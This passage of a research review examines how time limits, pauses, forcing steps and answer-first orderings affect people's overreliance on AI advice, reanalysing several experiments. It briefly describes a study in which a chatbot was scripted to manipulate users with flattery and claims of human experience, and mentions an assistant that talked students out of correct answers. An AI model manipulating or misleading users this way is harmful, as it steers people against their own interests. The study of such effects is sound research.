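Extra time can also lead people to follow the AI more. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) used spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks, and separated the time people had to answer alone from the time they then had to weigh the AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of the time for the first answer depended on the task.

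This seems to contradict Rastogi's first experiment, but the AI's answer came at a different point. Rastogi's participants saw it straight away, and those with more time moved away from it more often. Cao and colleagues' participants answered first and generally stuck to their answers. Perhaps time helps people move away from whichever answer they start with. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) began from a related prediction, that time pressure would increase overreliance when the AI's answer comes first but not necessarily when it comes later.

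Cao's result means that designers can't count on extra time to make people more independent of AI advice. It doesn't show that extra time increased overreliance, because some of the advice people followed may have been good.

How long people take to respond is weak evidence of whether extra time reduces overreliance. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who took longer after seeing an AI's recommendation moved their estimates further towards it. The researchers warn against concluding that the extra time caused the movement, because people who decide to change an answer need time to move the slider. A slow response may also come from a hard case, an interruption or time spent editing rather than thinking carefully.

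### Adding a pause

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) comes closer to testing whether people should take longer than they choose to. Participants answered 30 science questions alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI out of 10. In one group, whenever a participant's latest rating was above 8, the software asked them to consider the next piece of advice carefully and made them wait 10 seconds before giving a final answer.

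The pauses reduced overreliance when trust was high, and final answers became more accurate. This is the most direct support for adding time, but it comes from groups of about 30 people, and Srinivasan and Thomason chart the results without stating their size. The overreliance result must rest on relatively few decisions, because a decision counted only if the participant trusted the AI highly, disagreed with it and received wrong advice. The request to think carefully may have mattered as much as the 10 seconds. Participants could also avoid the pause by rating their trust at 8 or lower, which would change who counted as highly trusting.

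The researchers also tried delaying the AI's answer. When trust was low, some participants saw a message for 10 seconds saying that the AI was thinking. The delay did not noticeably improve their use of advice or their accuracy.

Waiting for an answer can make it seem better than it is. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people the same chatbot model but had it take 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start responding. People used it to write things such as slogans, or to get advice on problems such as a colleague's lack of focus. The delay barely changed how they used the chatbot, but those who waited 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 or 20. Many took the longer delays as a sign that the chatbot was deliberating.

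Tan and colleagues did not test whether people accepted more errors, because their tasks had no single right answer. Still, a designer who slows down a chatbot to encourage scepticism may make its answers more convincing. A delay makes more sense if people can work on the case while they wait, which was the idea behind the 30-second wait that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested in 2021.

### When extra time can help

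*Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* points out that thinking more slowly helps only if it makes people more likely to think soundly. For example, one of Srinivasan and Thomason's questions is whether it takes three or four basic units of DNA to encode one amino acid. Someone who knows that DNA has four kinds of unit and has to encode 20 amino acids can work out that the answer is three, because two units give only 16 combinations and three give 64. Ten seconds might be enough for them to catch an AI that answers "four", but even ten minutes might not help someone who doesn't know those numbers.

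Time therefore helps when people have some way to check the answer and use the time to do it. The fact-checking raters who slowed down for a bonus probably lacked an effective way to check. Shaw and Nave's participants could often have caught a wrong answer, since people with no time limit solved almost half of the puzzles without the chatbot. But once participants had opened the chatbot and read its answer, they seldom used the unlimited time to work the puzzle out themselves.

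People who suspect that a chatbot is wrong may still use it to check its own answers. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes nine quiz participants who relied heavily on a chatbot and often paused for a long time before writing to it. The researchers interpret these pauses as a sign of doubt. But instead of looking for another source, the participants asked the chatbot more questions, and its replies could persuade them again.

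Before extending a deadline, an organisation can check how often reviewers run out of time. If most finish early, a longer limit will probably change little. If many are still working at the deadline, the organisation can give a randomly chosen group more time on a mix of cases where the AI is known to be right or wrong. It also helps to record whether these reviewers open the source documents during the extra time. Those who never do may need a reason to open them, or a step in the process that requires it.

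## Cognitive forcing functions: making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function requires people to do something before they can accept the AI's advice, such as waiting, answering a question or giving an answer of their own. People can complete this step without doing the thinking it is meant to prompt.

### From diagnosis to AI advice

Cognitive forcing functions come from medicine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, point out that doctors who make a wrong diagnosis often have the knowledge to make the right one but put the information together badly. Doctors can be taught about common biases, but they then have to remember the lesson at the right moment. A forcing function acts while the doctor is deciding. It can be a checklist, a pause known as a diagnostic time-out, or a requirement to rule out an alternative. For example, a doctor who thinks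 that a patient with chest pain is having a panic attack might have to record why it isn't a heart attack. Buçinca and colleagues cite research suggesting that such steps improve diagnosis more than teaching does.

A forcing function can push people to check when they otherwise would not, but it does little to raise their chance of finding the error once they look (*d* in the inequality *q* × *d* × *V* > *C*). For example, prompting a doctor to rule out a heart attack helps only if the doctor knows the signs of one.

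Buçinca and colleagues expected the method to work with AI advice because they doubted that people weigh each recommendation. They argue that people form a general impression of how good the AI is and use that impression to decide whether to follow it. An explanation can strengthen the impression even if nobody reads it closely.

### The meal experiment

To test this, the researchers recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the results of 199. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to reduce the carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. For each meal, they chose one ingredient to remove and another to replace it, each from a list of about ten. Someone guessing at random would get the first choice right 10% of the time and both right 1% of the time.

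The AI was a simulation, so the researchers could control its mistakes. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements for the one highest in carbohydrates, showing how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar its flavour was. In a quarter of the meals, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the next highest, which contained few. Given a plate of rice, salmon and broccoli, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. Anyone who compared its list with the photograph could notice that the rice was missing.

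The experiment had three forcing designs:

- *On demand*: the advice stayed hidden unless the participant clicked a button to see it.
- *Update*: participants made both choices alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- *Wait*: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

The comparison groups saw the same advice and explanation immediately, and some also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Another group had no AI. Each participant worked under two randomly chosen conditions, with 12 scored meals in each.

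| | No AI | Explained advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Both of the AI's wrong choices followed | – | 30% | 26% |

When people chose which ingredient to remove, forcing them to think first lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 16 points (*p* = 0.003) and raised correct answers by 19. They were still 22 points less accurate on these meals than people who had no AI, but without forcing the gap was 41 points. None of the bonuses or longer deadlines in earlier experiments reduced that gap by nearly as much.

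The results are weaker for the full decision, which also includes the replacement. More people got both choices right when the AI was wrong, but the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant.

One reason may be that these designs make people engage with an explanation that covers only the option the AI chose, an objection Miller (2023) raises in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* A participant who noticed the forgotten rice still had only figures about replacing broccoli. Among people who removed the right ingredient despite wrong advice, about a third also found the best replacement, roughly the same share as among people with no AI. When the advice was right, so that the figures covered the right ingredient, the share was about 60%, as inferred from the averages.

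### Why overall accuracy did not improve

Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy across all the meals, although Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that it would help. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals. On those meals, the averages imply that people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the advice immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. That five-point loss cancels most of the 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong.

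That five-point loss is an estimate from rounded averages, and the true loss could be zero. If the loss is real and both effects stay the same elsewhere, forcing improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about 21% of cases. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, forcing would lower accuracy by two or three points. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest forcing designs only on the small share of cases where they are likely to help.

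Failing to use good advice was also the larger problem in this task. Someone who copied every recommendation would have removed the right ingredient 75% of the time, compared with 56% for people given advice with explanations and 57% for people given forcing functions.

The three forcing designs did not differ detectably, but this is only weak evidence that they work equally well, because the number of decisions analysed implies only about 44 people per design, each with three pieces of wrong advice. The designs may also have worked in different ways. For example, people in the on-demand group who never clicked the button never saw the wrong advice, so they could avoid its influence without becoming better at judging it.

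The researchers excluded 49 people who had mostly chosen to remove ingredients that were not on the photographed plate. A careless person who copied the AI would have passed this check, because the AI only suggested removing ingredients that were on the plate. Copying took longer or required a click in the forcing groups, so the check could have excluded more careless people from those groups and made forcing look somewhat better than it was.

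### What participants thought of the designs

The ratings in the meal experiment support a narrower conclusion than the one people often cite it for, that users dislike the designs that protect them best. After each set of meals, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | No AI | Explained advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
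| Trusts the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

Ratings of cognitive forcing and of AI advice with explanations differed significantly only on complexity. Forcing did not make the task feel harder, and people preferred it to having no AI.

The claim of a wider trade-off rests on correlations. People who trusted the AI more, or were more eager to use it, did worse on the meals where it was wrong. People who found the task difficult were better at picking the ingredient to remove from those meals. But someone who notices that the AI has overlooked the rice has a good reason to trust it less. The correlations can't show whether catching errors caused the low ratings of the AI. If it did, those ratings are not a downside of forcing people to think.

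### Who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing helps mainly people who already like to think. They measured this trait, called need for cognition, with four questions and split participants into a high and a low half. In this table, each arrow goes from the figure for explained advice to the figure for forcing.

| | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
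| AI's wrong ingredient removed | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.89 → 3.56 | 3.93 → 3.93 |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.75 → 3.44 | 3.73 → 3.86 |

They concluded that forcing benefited the high group more and might therefore widen the gap between the groups. But they based this on finding significant improvements in one group and not the other, and did not test whether the improvements differed. Later papers, including *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, repeat the conclusion.

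The high group accepted the wrong ingredient 20 percentage points less often, and the low group 13 points less often. The 7-point difference has a standard error of about 10 if the four percentages are independent. The difference in getting both choices right is 6 points, with a standard error of about 4. Both groups became much better at removing the right ingredient, by 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group. The experiment is compatible with either a larger benefit for people who enjoy thinking or an equal benefit for both groups.

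When the AI gave ordinary advice with an explanation, people who enjoy thinking accepted its wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. The others more often chose a different wrong ingredient, which doesn't count as overreliance. They were no better at spotting the AI's errors, since both groups removed the right ingredient less than 10% of the time.

The high group trusted the AI significantly less with cognitive forcing and were less keen to use it, while the low group's ratings hardly changed. If that pattern is real, the people most likely to complain about a forced step may be those who use it well.

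### Hiding part of the explanation

The forcing designs in the meal experiment delayed or hid the AI's advice. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) instead tested showing the advice immediately but leaving out part of the explanation, so that people had to work out the rest.

In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each connection had a length. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received the AI's suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and the fewest with a full explanation.

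This only partly supports the 2021 result. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing did better than a full explanation that appeared immediately, but de Jong and colleagues found the opposite in the corresponding comparison.

The tasks may account for the difference. If an explanation sets out every step of a route, a person can check it by adding up the lengths. Removing some of the steps forces the person to think, but also makes checking slower. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* summarizes their finding as explanations reducing overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is simple. In the meal task, the explanation gave figures for the AI's chosen replacements, which did not reveal the ingredient the AI had missed. People had to look at the photograph to find it.

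Need for cognition mattered here too, since people who scored high on it benefited more from the AI's explanations. Difficulty also mattered. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, says that participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason through the problem and otherwise relied on the AI. A forced step may therefore help least on the hardest cases, where an organisation may most want a second judgment.

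### Where forcing failed

Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods with a positive influence on reliance, but cite only one study for it. There seems to be no direct replication of the meal experiment and no meta-analysis of forcing with AI advice. The closest evidence comes from other forcing steps in other tasks, and several of those steps failed.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, describe an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, and the failure was most pronounced among people with a low need for cognition.

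Bias may be especially hard to catch this way because it shows up only across many cases, whereas an overlooked portion of rice is visible in a single photograph. Someone who thinks carefully about one patient may find nothing wrong with the recommendation, even if the AI tends to treat that patient's group as more dangerous.

Changing the form of the advice has worked better in a related task. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call for medical help or the police in mental health crises. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI instead gave descriptive flags, which point something out without recommending an action,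 participants kept to their original, unbiased decisions. People can still accept a recommendation after a forced pause, whereas a flag leaves the decision to them. The two experiments differ in other ways, so they don't show that flags beat forcing on the same cases.

A persuasive explanation can also undo the benefit of making people decide first. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, some participants made their own decision and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They overrelied about as much as people who received an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice. The researchers suggest that an argument against a person's own answer was persuasive enough to cancel the effect of deciding first.

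Writing tasks are difficult in another way, because there may be no single answer to commit to. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) tested forcing with AI-generated text and found that writing an answer first did not offset the damage from hallucinations, which are statements the AI made up.

### A warning with and without a forced reply

Most of these experiments add a forced step to the ordinary advice, so they can't show whether the effort matters or whether any signal to be careful would have the same effect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues separated the two in a preregistered experiment with 150 people.

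Participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and to research a work presentation. At ten set points, the chatbot used flattery, claims of human experience or other manipulative tactics to try to steer them. For example, it recommended one hotel as "a boutique gem" but described a cheaper, better-rated one nearby in a single plain sentence. Participants could check the ratings and prices through links.

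In two of the groups, a separate program monitored the chat. When it detected a manipulative message, a cartoon dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked a question about it. One group could dismiss the question, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

| | Followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning, reply optional | 53.7% |
| Warning, written reply required | 63.0% |

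The researchers had predicted that the warning with a required reply would give the strongest protection, but only the warning without one produced a significant reduction compared with no warning (*p* = 0.004 after correcting for multiple tests). The two warnings did not differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.194), so the results don't show that requiring a reply did harm. With about 30 people per group, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

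Two other groups read about the tactics before they started, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message. Neither briefing significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot.

Being steered towards a worse hotel differs somewhat from accepting a wrong answer, and some of the ten suggestions were matters of taste. But the result is still a reason to include a group that gets only a plain warning when testing a forced step. Without that comparison, researchers could credit the extra thinking for an improvement that came from telling people where to look.

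### Questions about an AI's plan

Some AI tools now show a plan of their steps before they present a finished draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about such plans in an experiment with 214 people.

Participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or finding the main themes in product reviews. The product-review task had 971 words of source material and a 521-word draft, so checking everything would have been slow. Three of the five plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered the questions for their group and then rated it again.

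- The *assumptions* group chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI must have assumed in order to include it. They could pick from a list or write their own answer.
- The *what-if* group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- The *both* group answered the two sets of questions in turn.
- The comparison group clicked a "Proceed" button.

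The assumptions question reduced overreliance the most, without adding to participants' mental load. Asking both sets of questions brought no extra benefit and may have been worse than asking one. But participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a designer who went by users' preferences would have chosen the less effective type.

The difference may arise because asking what the AI assumed invites people to doubt a step, while asking what would happen if a step failed takes for granted that the step belongs in the plan. If a plan for summarising customer complaints begins by removing all one-star reviews, the assumptions question directs people to the problem. Someone answering the what-if question might explain why the step is important without considering whether it is right.

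No participant did these writing tasks without AI, so the experiment can't measure overreliance in the strict sense. The three planted errors were also of different kinds and in different tasks, so it's hard to say which kind of mistake the questions help with.

The three designs in the meal experiment only changed when, or whether, the AI's suggestion appeared, and left people to decide what to think about. None of them made people consider why the suggestion might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the experiment that way. The assumptions question is a more specific forcing function.

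### Is "stop and think" an interesting result?

In a 2022 post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman, who studies how people make decisions with data, wrote that this kind of research disappointed her. Her first reaction was, "all you have to do is interrupt people to improve their decisions?" If a pop-up is enough to stop people making a mistake, they probably weren't thinking about the decision at all. She suspects that the harder problems arise when people do think, but start from mistaken beliefs. Similarly, many of the students whom Jones and colleagues' assistant talked out of correct answers were thinking, but with bad information.

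Hullman also argues against her own reaction, saying that a simple interruption may have a large effect compared with the alternatives, and that researchers should report it if it does. Otherwise they may credit a sophisticated explanation for an improvement that came from interrupting people. A commenter on the blog adds that interrupting oneself is harder than it sounds, giving the example of a driver who arrives at work after 45 minutes and realises they paid no attention to the journey.

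The best reply to the objection is that interrupting people is often not enough. In the meal experiment, people who used forcing functions still removed the wrong ingredient the AI suggested almost half the time, and the forcing designs in the psychiatric experiment had no visible benefit. In the writing tasks, two questions both interrupted people, but one reduced overreliance more. So the content of the interruption matters, and researchers still have to find out which content works.

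Hullman's most useful suggestion is to use a plain interruption as a baseline. A study of a new forcing question could give one group a question that takes the same time but is unrelated to the AI's error. Any improvement beyond that group's would come from what the forcing question made people think about.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The successful experiments had errors that people could find in the material in front of them.

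| Forced step | Where a person could find the problem | Effect on accepting bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, ask for the advice or answer first | In the photograph of the meal | Fell on the first choice, compared with explained advice |
| Work out the rest of an explanation | In the network or the text | Fell compared with no explanation, but less than with a full one |
| Name an assumption behind a step | In the AI's plan | Fell compared with clicking "Proceed" |
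| Reply in writing to a warning | In the chat, or by following a link | No detectable benefit over the warning alone |
| Three forcing designs in psychiatric cases | Perhaps only by comparing many cases | No reduction found |

Visible errors can't be the whole explanation, because people could check the hotels and a forced reply still had no detectable added effect. The warning had already described the tactic to look for. A forced step probably helps most when it directs attention to something people would otherwise overlook, and least when another part of the screen already points it out.

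The effect of a forcing function also depends on what people see next. Deciding on their own first gave people little protection against overreliance if the next screen showed an argument that they were wrong. Hiding half of a useful explanation makes people work harder, but it also removes information they could have used to catch the AI's error.

These explanations came after the results, and the experiments differ in too many ways to show which feature matters most. The participants ranged from online workers choosing ingredients to people assessing psychiatric risk, and the comparison groups received anything from no explanation to a full one. A direct test would use the same errors in every condition and vary only whether the forced question pointed to them.

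Until someone runs that test, the safer choice is a step that makes people do part of the check. For example, a company that uses AI to read invoices could require the reviewers who approve them to type in the total from the original document before seeing the AI's figure. The software could then highlight any difference. A 30-second wait would take longer and wouldn't ensure that the reviewer checked the invoice.

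## Showing the AI's answer later

Showing the AI's answer later is meant to weaken users' anchoring on it. Designers can, for example, make a reviewer type in an invoice total before seeing the AI's figure. They can also slow the software down, hide the advice behind a button, or switch the AI on only near the end of a task.

| Form | What it does to anchoring | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
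| Answer first, then revise | The person's own answer becomes a competing anchor | People keep a wrong answer when the AI is right |
| Wait for a slow system | Weakens it if people work on the case while they wait | The wait changes how good the AI seems |
| Ask for advice when wanted | Removes it for people who never ask, but not for people who ask immediately | People who are wrong but confident don't ask |
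| AI only in the last part of a task | The person's own draft sets the direction | Help comes too late to use |

The 2021 meal experiment tested the first three forms and detected no difference between them, but it had too few participants to rule out a difference. Most other studies have tested having people answer before they see the AI's answer.

### Answering before seeing a risk score

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to read 40 short profiles and estimate either the chance that a defendant would be rearrested or miss court, or the chance that a borrower would default. The researchers knew the actual outcome in every case. They analysed responses from 1,156 people in the defendant task and 732 in the loan task, divided among six conditions. Some people never saw a statistical model's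 risk score, some saw it immediately, and some gave their own estimate first and revised it after seeing the score.

Each estimate earned 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives a borrower a 30% chance of defaulting scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if the borrower defaults.

| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
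| No risk score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Risk score shown immediately | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Answer first: estimate before seeing the score | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Answer first: final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People made the best estimates in both tasks when they answered before seeing the score, but the advantage over seeing it immediately was only 0.03 standard deviations for defendants (*p* = 0.041) and 0.05 for loans (*p* = 0.019). With groups of this size, effects that small could be significant only if each of a person's 40 estimates counted as a separate observation. Some people are better at the task than others, so one person's estimates are not independent, and the evidence is probably weaker than those *p*-values suggest.

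The estimates people gave before seeing the score were almost as good as those of people who had the score on the screen, and they account for about 70% of the answer-first group's improvement over having no score. Green and Chen think participants learned from the scores they had seen on earlier cases. If so, answering first helped mainly as practice, because it let people compare their own estimate with the model's 40 times.

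Showing the model's score later did not help people tell when to trust it. In the answer-first group, people gave the score no more weight when it was closer to the truth, and in the loan task the more confident people did slightly worse. The experiment can't measure overreliance, because a 30% risk score isn't wrong just because the borrower defaults.

### Who goes first in reading X-rays

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists. In a similar experiment with lay people, Fogliato had earlier found no sign of anchoring and no difference in performance. The radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. The AI gave its confidence in each finding and added a red triangle if it was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output immediately. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's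 and could revise.

| | AI shown immediately | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*Only findings on which radiologists usually agree, so that the right answer is more certain.

The red triangles influenced radiologists who saw them from the start. These radiologists reported 48% of findings when the AI's confidence was just above the 60% threshold and 20% when it was just below, a gap of 28 points. In the answer-first group, the gap was 15 points.

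But the answer-first group hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Their results are therefore a rough baseline for how they would have done alone. Compared with that baseline, seeing the AI's answer from the start lowered accuracy by about 4 points where the AI was wrong. That drop is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5, so there may have been no overreliance in the strict sense.

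If the estimates in the table are right, answering first raises accuracy by 4 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 2 when the AI is right. It would then improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings, and this AI was wrong on about 6%. The overall accuracy figures are less informative than they look, because only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time.

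The order mattered most for non-critical findings. Radiologists who saw the AI's answer immediately reported 76% of the non-critical findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues, who made this comparison after seeing the results, suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings. If so, delaying the AI's answer changed decisions mainly where mistakes would do the least harm.

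Answering first may also make people less willing to consult anyone else. When radiologists disagreed with the AI, those who had answered first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

### Clinicians and a chatbot

Doctors revised their answers much more often in Everett, Bunning and colleagues' randomised trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Seventy doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Twenty-seven of the doctors consulted a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then pasted their answers into the chatbot and revised them.

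Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. The 95% interval for this 3-point difference is −1.7 to 7.6, so the trial doesn't show which order is better overall. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (*p* = 0.026). The answer-first group had scored 75% before consulting the chatbot, and the chatbot alone scored 87%.

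In the answer-first group, scores on those parts rose in 52 cases after doctors consulted the AI and fell in 12. These doctors were far more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists, possibly because the AI gave them a table that compared their diagnoses with its own and criticised each one. The radiologists saw a confidence figure and sometimes a red triangle. A critique gives people a reason to change their minds, but it can also lead them to abandon a right answer, as happened with Jones and colleagues' assistant. Everett and colleagues did not report how often doctors accepted wrong advice.

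The trial's chatbot was instructed to analyse each case independently, but doctors in the answer-first group had pasted in their own answers. In a sample of 29 of their cases, the chatbot's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matching cases where the AI went first. So when the chatbot agrees with a doctor who answered first, it may just be repeating the doctor's answer. Software can prevent this by generating the AI's answer before it receives the doctor's.

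In breast screening, where two readers often check each scan, "human-first" can mean that the first reader is a radiologist rather than an AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared these two arrangements. In both, the second reader was a radiologist who saw the first reader's opinion. These second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion when it came from the AI. So people who see an AI's opinion first don't necessarily defer to it more than they would to a colleague's. But the study doesn't show what happens when the same person answers before seeing the AI's opinion.

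### Why people keep their first answer

One reason people keep their own answer after seeing the AI's is confidence in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 decisions in which 27 people had given a different answer from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone with a 50% chance of switching would have about a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so accuracy alone does not explain the effect. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the sample is small.

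The type of answer may also matter. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists who had first estimated the percentage of tumour cells without the AI moved about halfway towards its figure on average. A numerical estimate allows such a compromise, whereas a radiologist has to either report a finding or not. But someone who moves halfway towards a badly wrong figure still ends up with a worse estimate.

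When the advice is good and people's own judgment is biased, answering first can remove most of the benefit. Joaquin (2023), in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, studied investment decisions, in which people tend to react too little to new information. One group got accurate algorithmic advice before deciding, another decided first and then revised, and a third got no advice. Only the group that saw the advice first was significantly more accurate than the group without advice. People who had decided first used the advice a little, but their biased estimates limited how much they improved.

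However, people don't always anchor on advice. Joaquin also describes five experiments by Rader and colleagues (2015), which compared the same two orders using advice close to what most people would have answered on their own. People who saw the advice first ended up further from it than people who answered first and then revised. Rader and colleagues suggest that seeing advice leads people to ask whether the true answer is higher or lower, which moves their answers away from the advice. The effect was stronger in people who doubted the advice. Across a wider range of advice, the two orders produced similar accuracy.

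A person's opinion of the adviser can therefore matter as much as when they see its answer. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes an experiment that varies both, by combining AI-first and human-first orders with warnings about the AI's accuracy, but it does not yet report results.

Reading other information before the AI's answer can also reduce the answer's influence. In Wang, Goyal and colleagues' *First Impressions* (2026), 278 people rated four Amazon products three times: after reading the description, after reading either an AI summary or customer reviews, and after reading the other. The researchers reversed the tone of some summaries so that they contradicted the reviews. AI summaries changed people's opinions more when they came before the reviews, while the reviews were about equally influential in either position.

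Everyone in that experiment rated the product before reading the summary or the reviews, so giving an early answer can't explain the difference. Reading the reviews first apparently made people harder to sway. The experiment measured opinions, not errors, but it suggests that reviewers should read the source material before they see the AI's answer, even if they don't record a decision first. Reading the source afterwards may also correct the impression left by a misleading summary, if people do it.

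### Waiting for a slow system

*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) describes experiments, first published in 2019, with an algorithm whose responses were deliberately delayed. People did simple visual recognition tasks online or in person. With the slower algorithm, they followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less, which suggests they judged the advice better.

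Park's participants said in interviews that they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. For them, waiting had much the same effect as answering first, but it left them no recorded answer to defend. Waiting might do less for online workers who can switch to another window until the advice appears. For example, when Srinivasan and Thomason showed a ten-second "thinking" message, people did not use the advice any better.

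The delay also affects how good the AI seems, but experiments disagree on the direction. Participants in Tan and colleagues' study found the chatbot more thoughtful when it took longer to answer, although some became frustrated or began to doubt its reliability. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people trusted prediction algorithms less when they responded slowly. Perhaps people expect a calculation to be instant but think a chatbot deliberates like a person. None of the experiments covered here compared the two directly.

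Maastricht University's *A system's response time and its psychological consequences* suggests that managers could adjust an algorithm's speed to make staff trust it more. That makes sense if staff ignore good predictions, but it would worsen overreliance if they already accept bad ones. Changing the speed would affect how much staff trust the algorithm, but would not help them identify which of its answers are wrong.

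### Asking for advice only when wanted

Hiding the AI's answer behind a button protects people from its mistakes only when they don't press the button. Shaw and Nave's participants who opened the chatbot usually accepted its wrong answers. In the film-question experiments, people asked the AI about most questions, so having to ask gave them little protection.

People have good reason to ask for the AI's answer when they are unsure, but that is also when they are least able to tell whether it is wrong. Someone who asks before looking at the case has no view of their own to compare with the AI's. People who are confident but mistaken may never ask, so the AI can't correct them.

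A designer could have people answer first and then show the AI's answer only if it differs. People would then not need to recognise their own doubt, and the software would interrupt them only when their answer and the AI's disagreed. None of these experiments tested that combination, and the veterinary radiologists' behaviour suggests that many people would keep their first answer.

### A chatbot early, late or throughout

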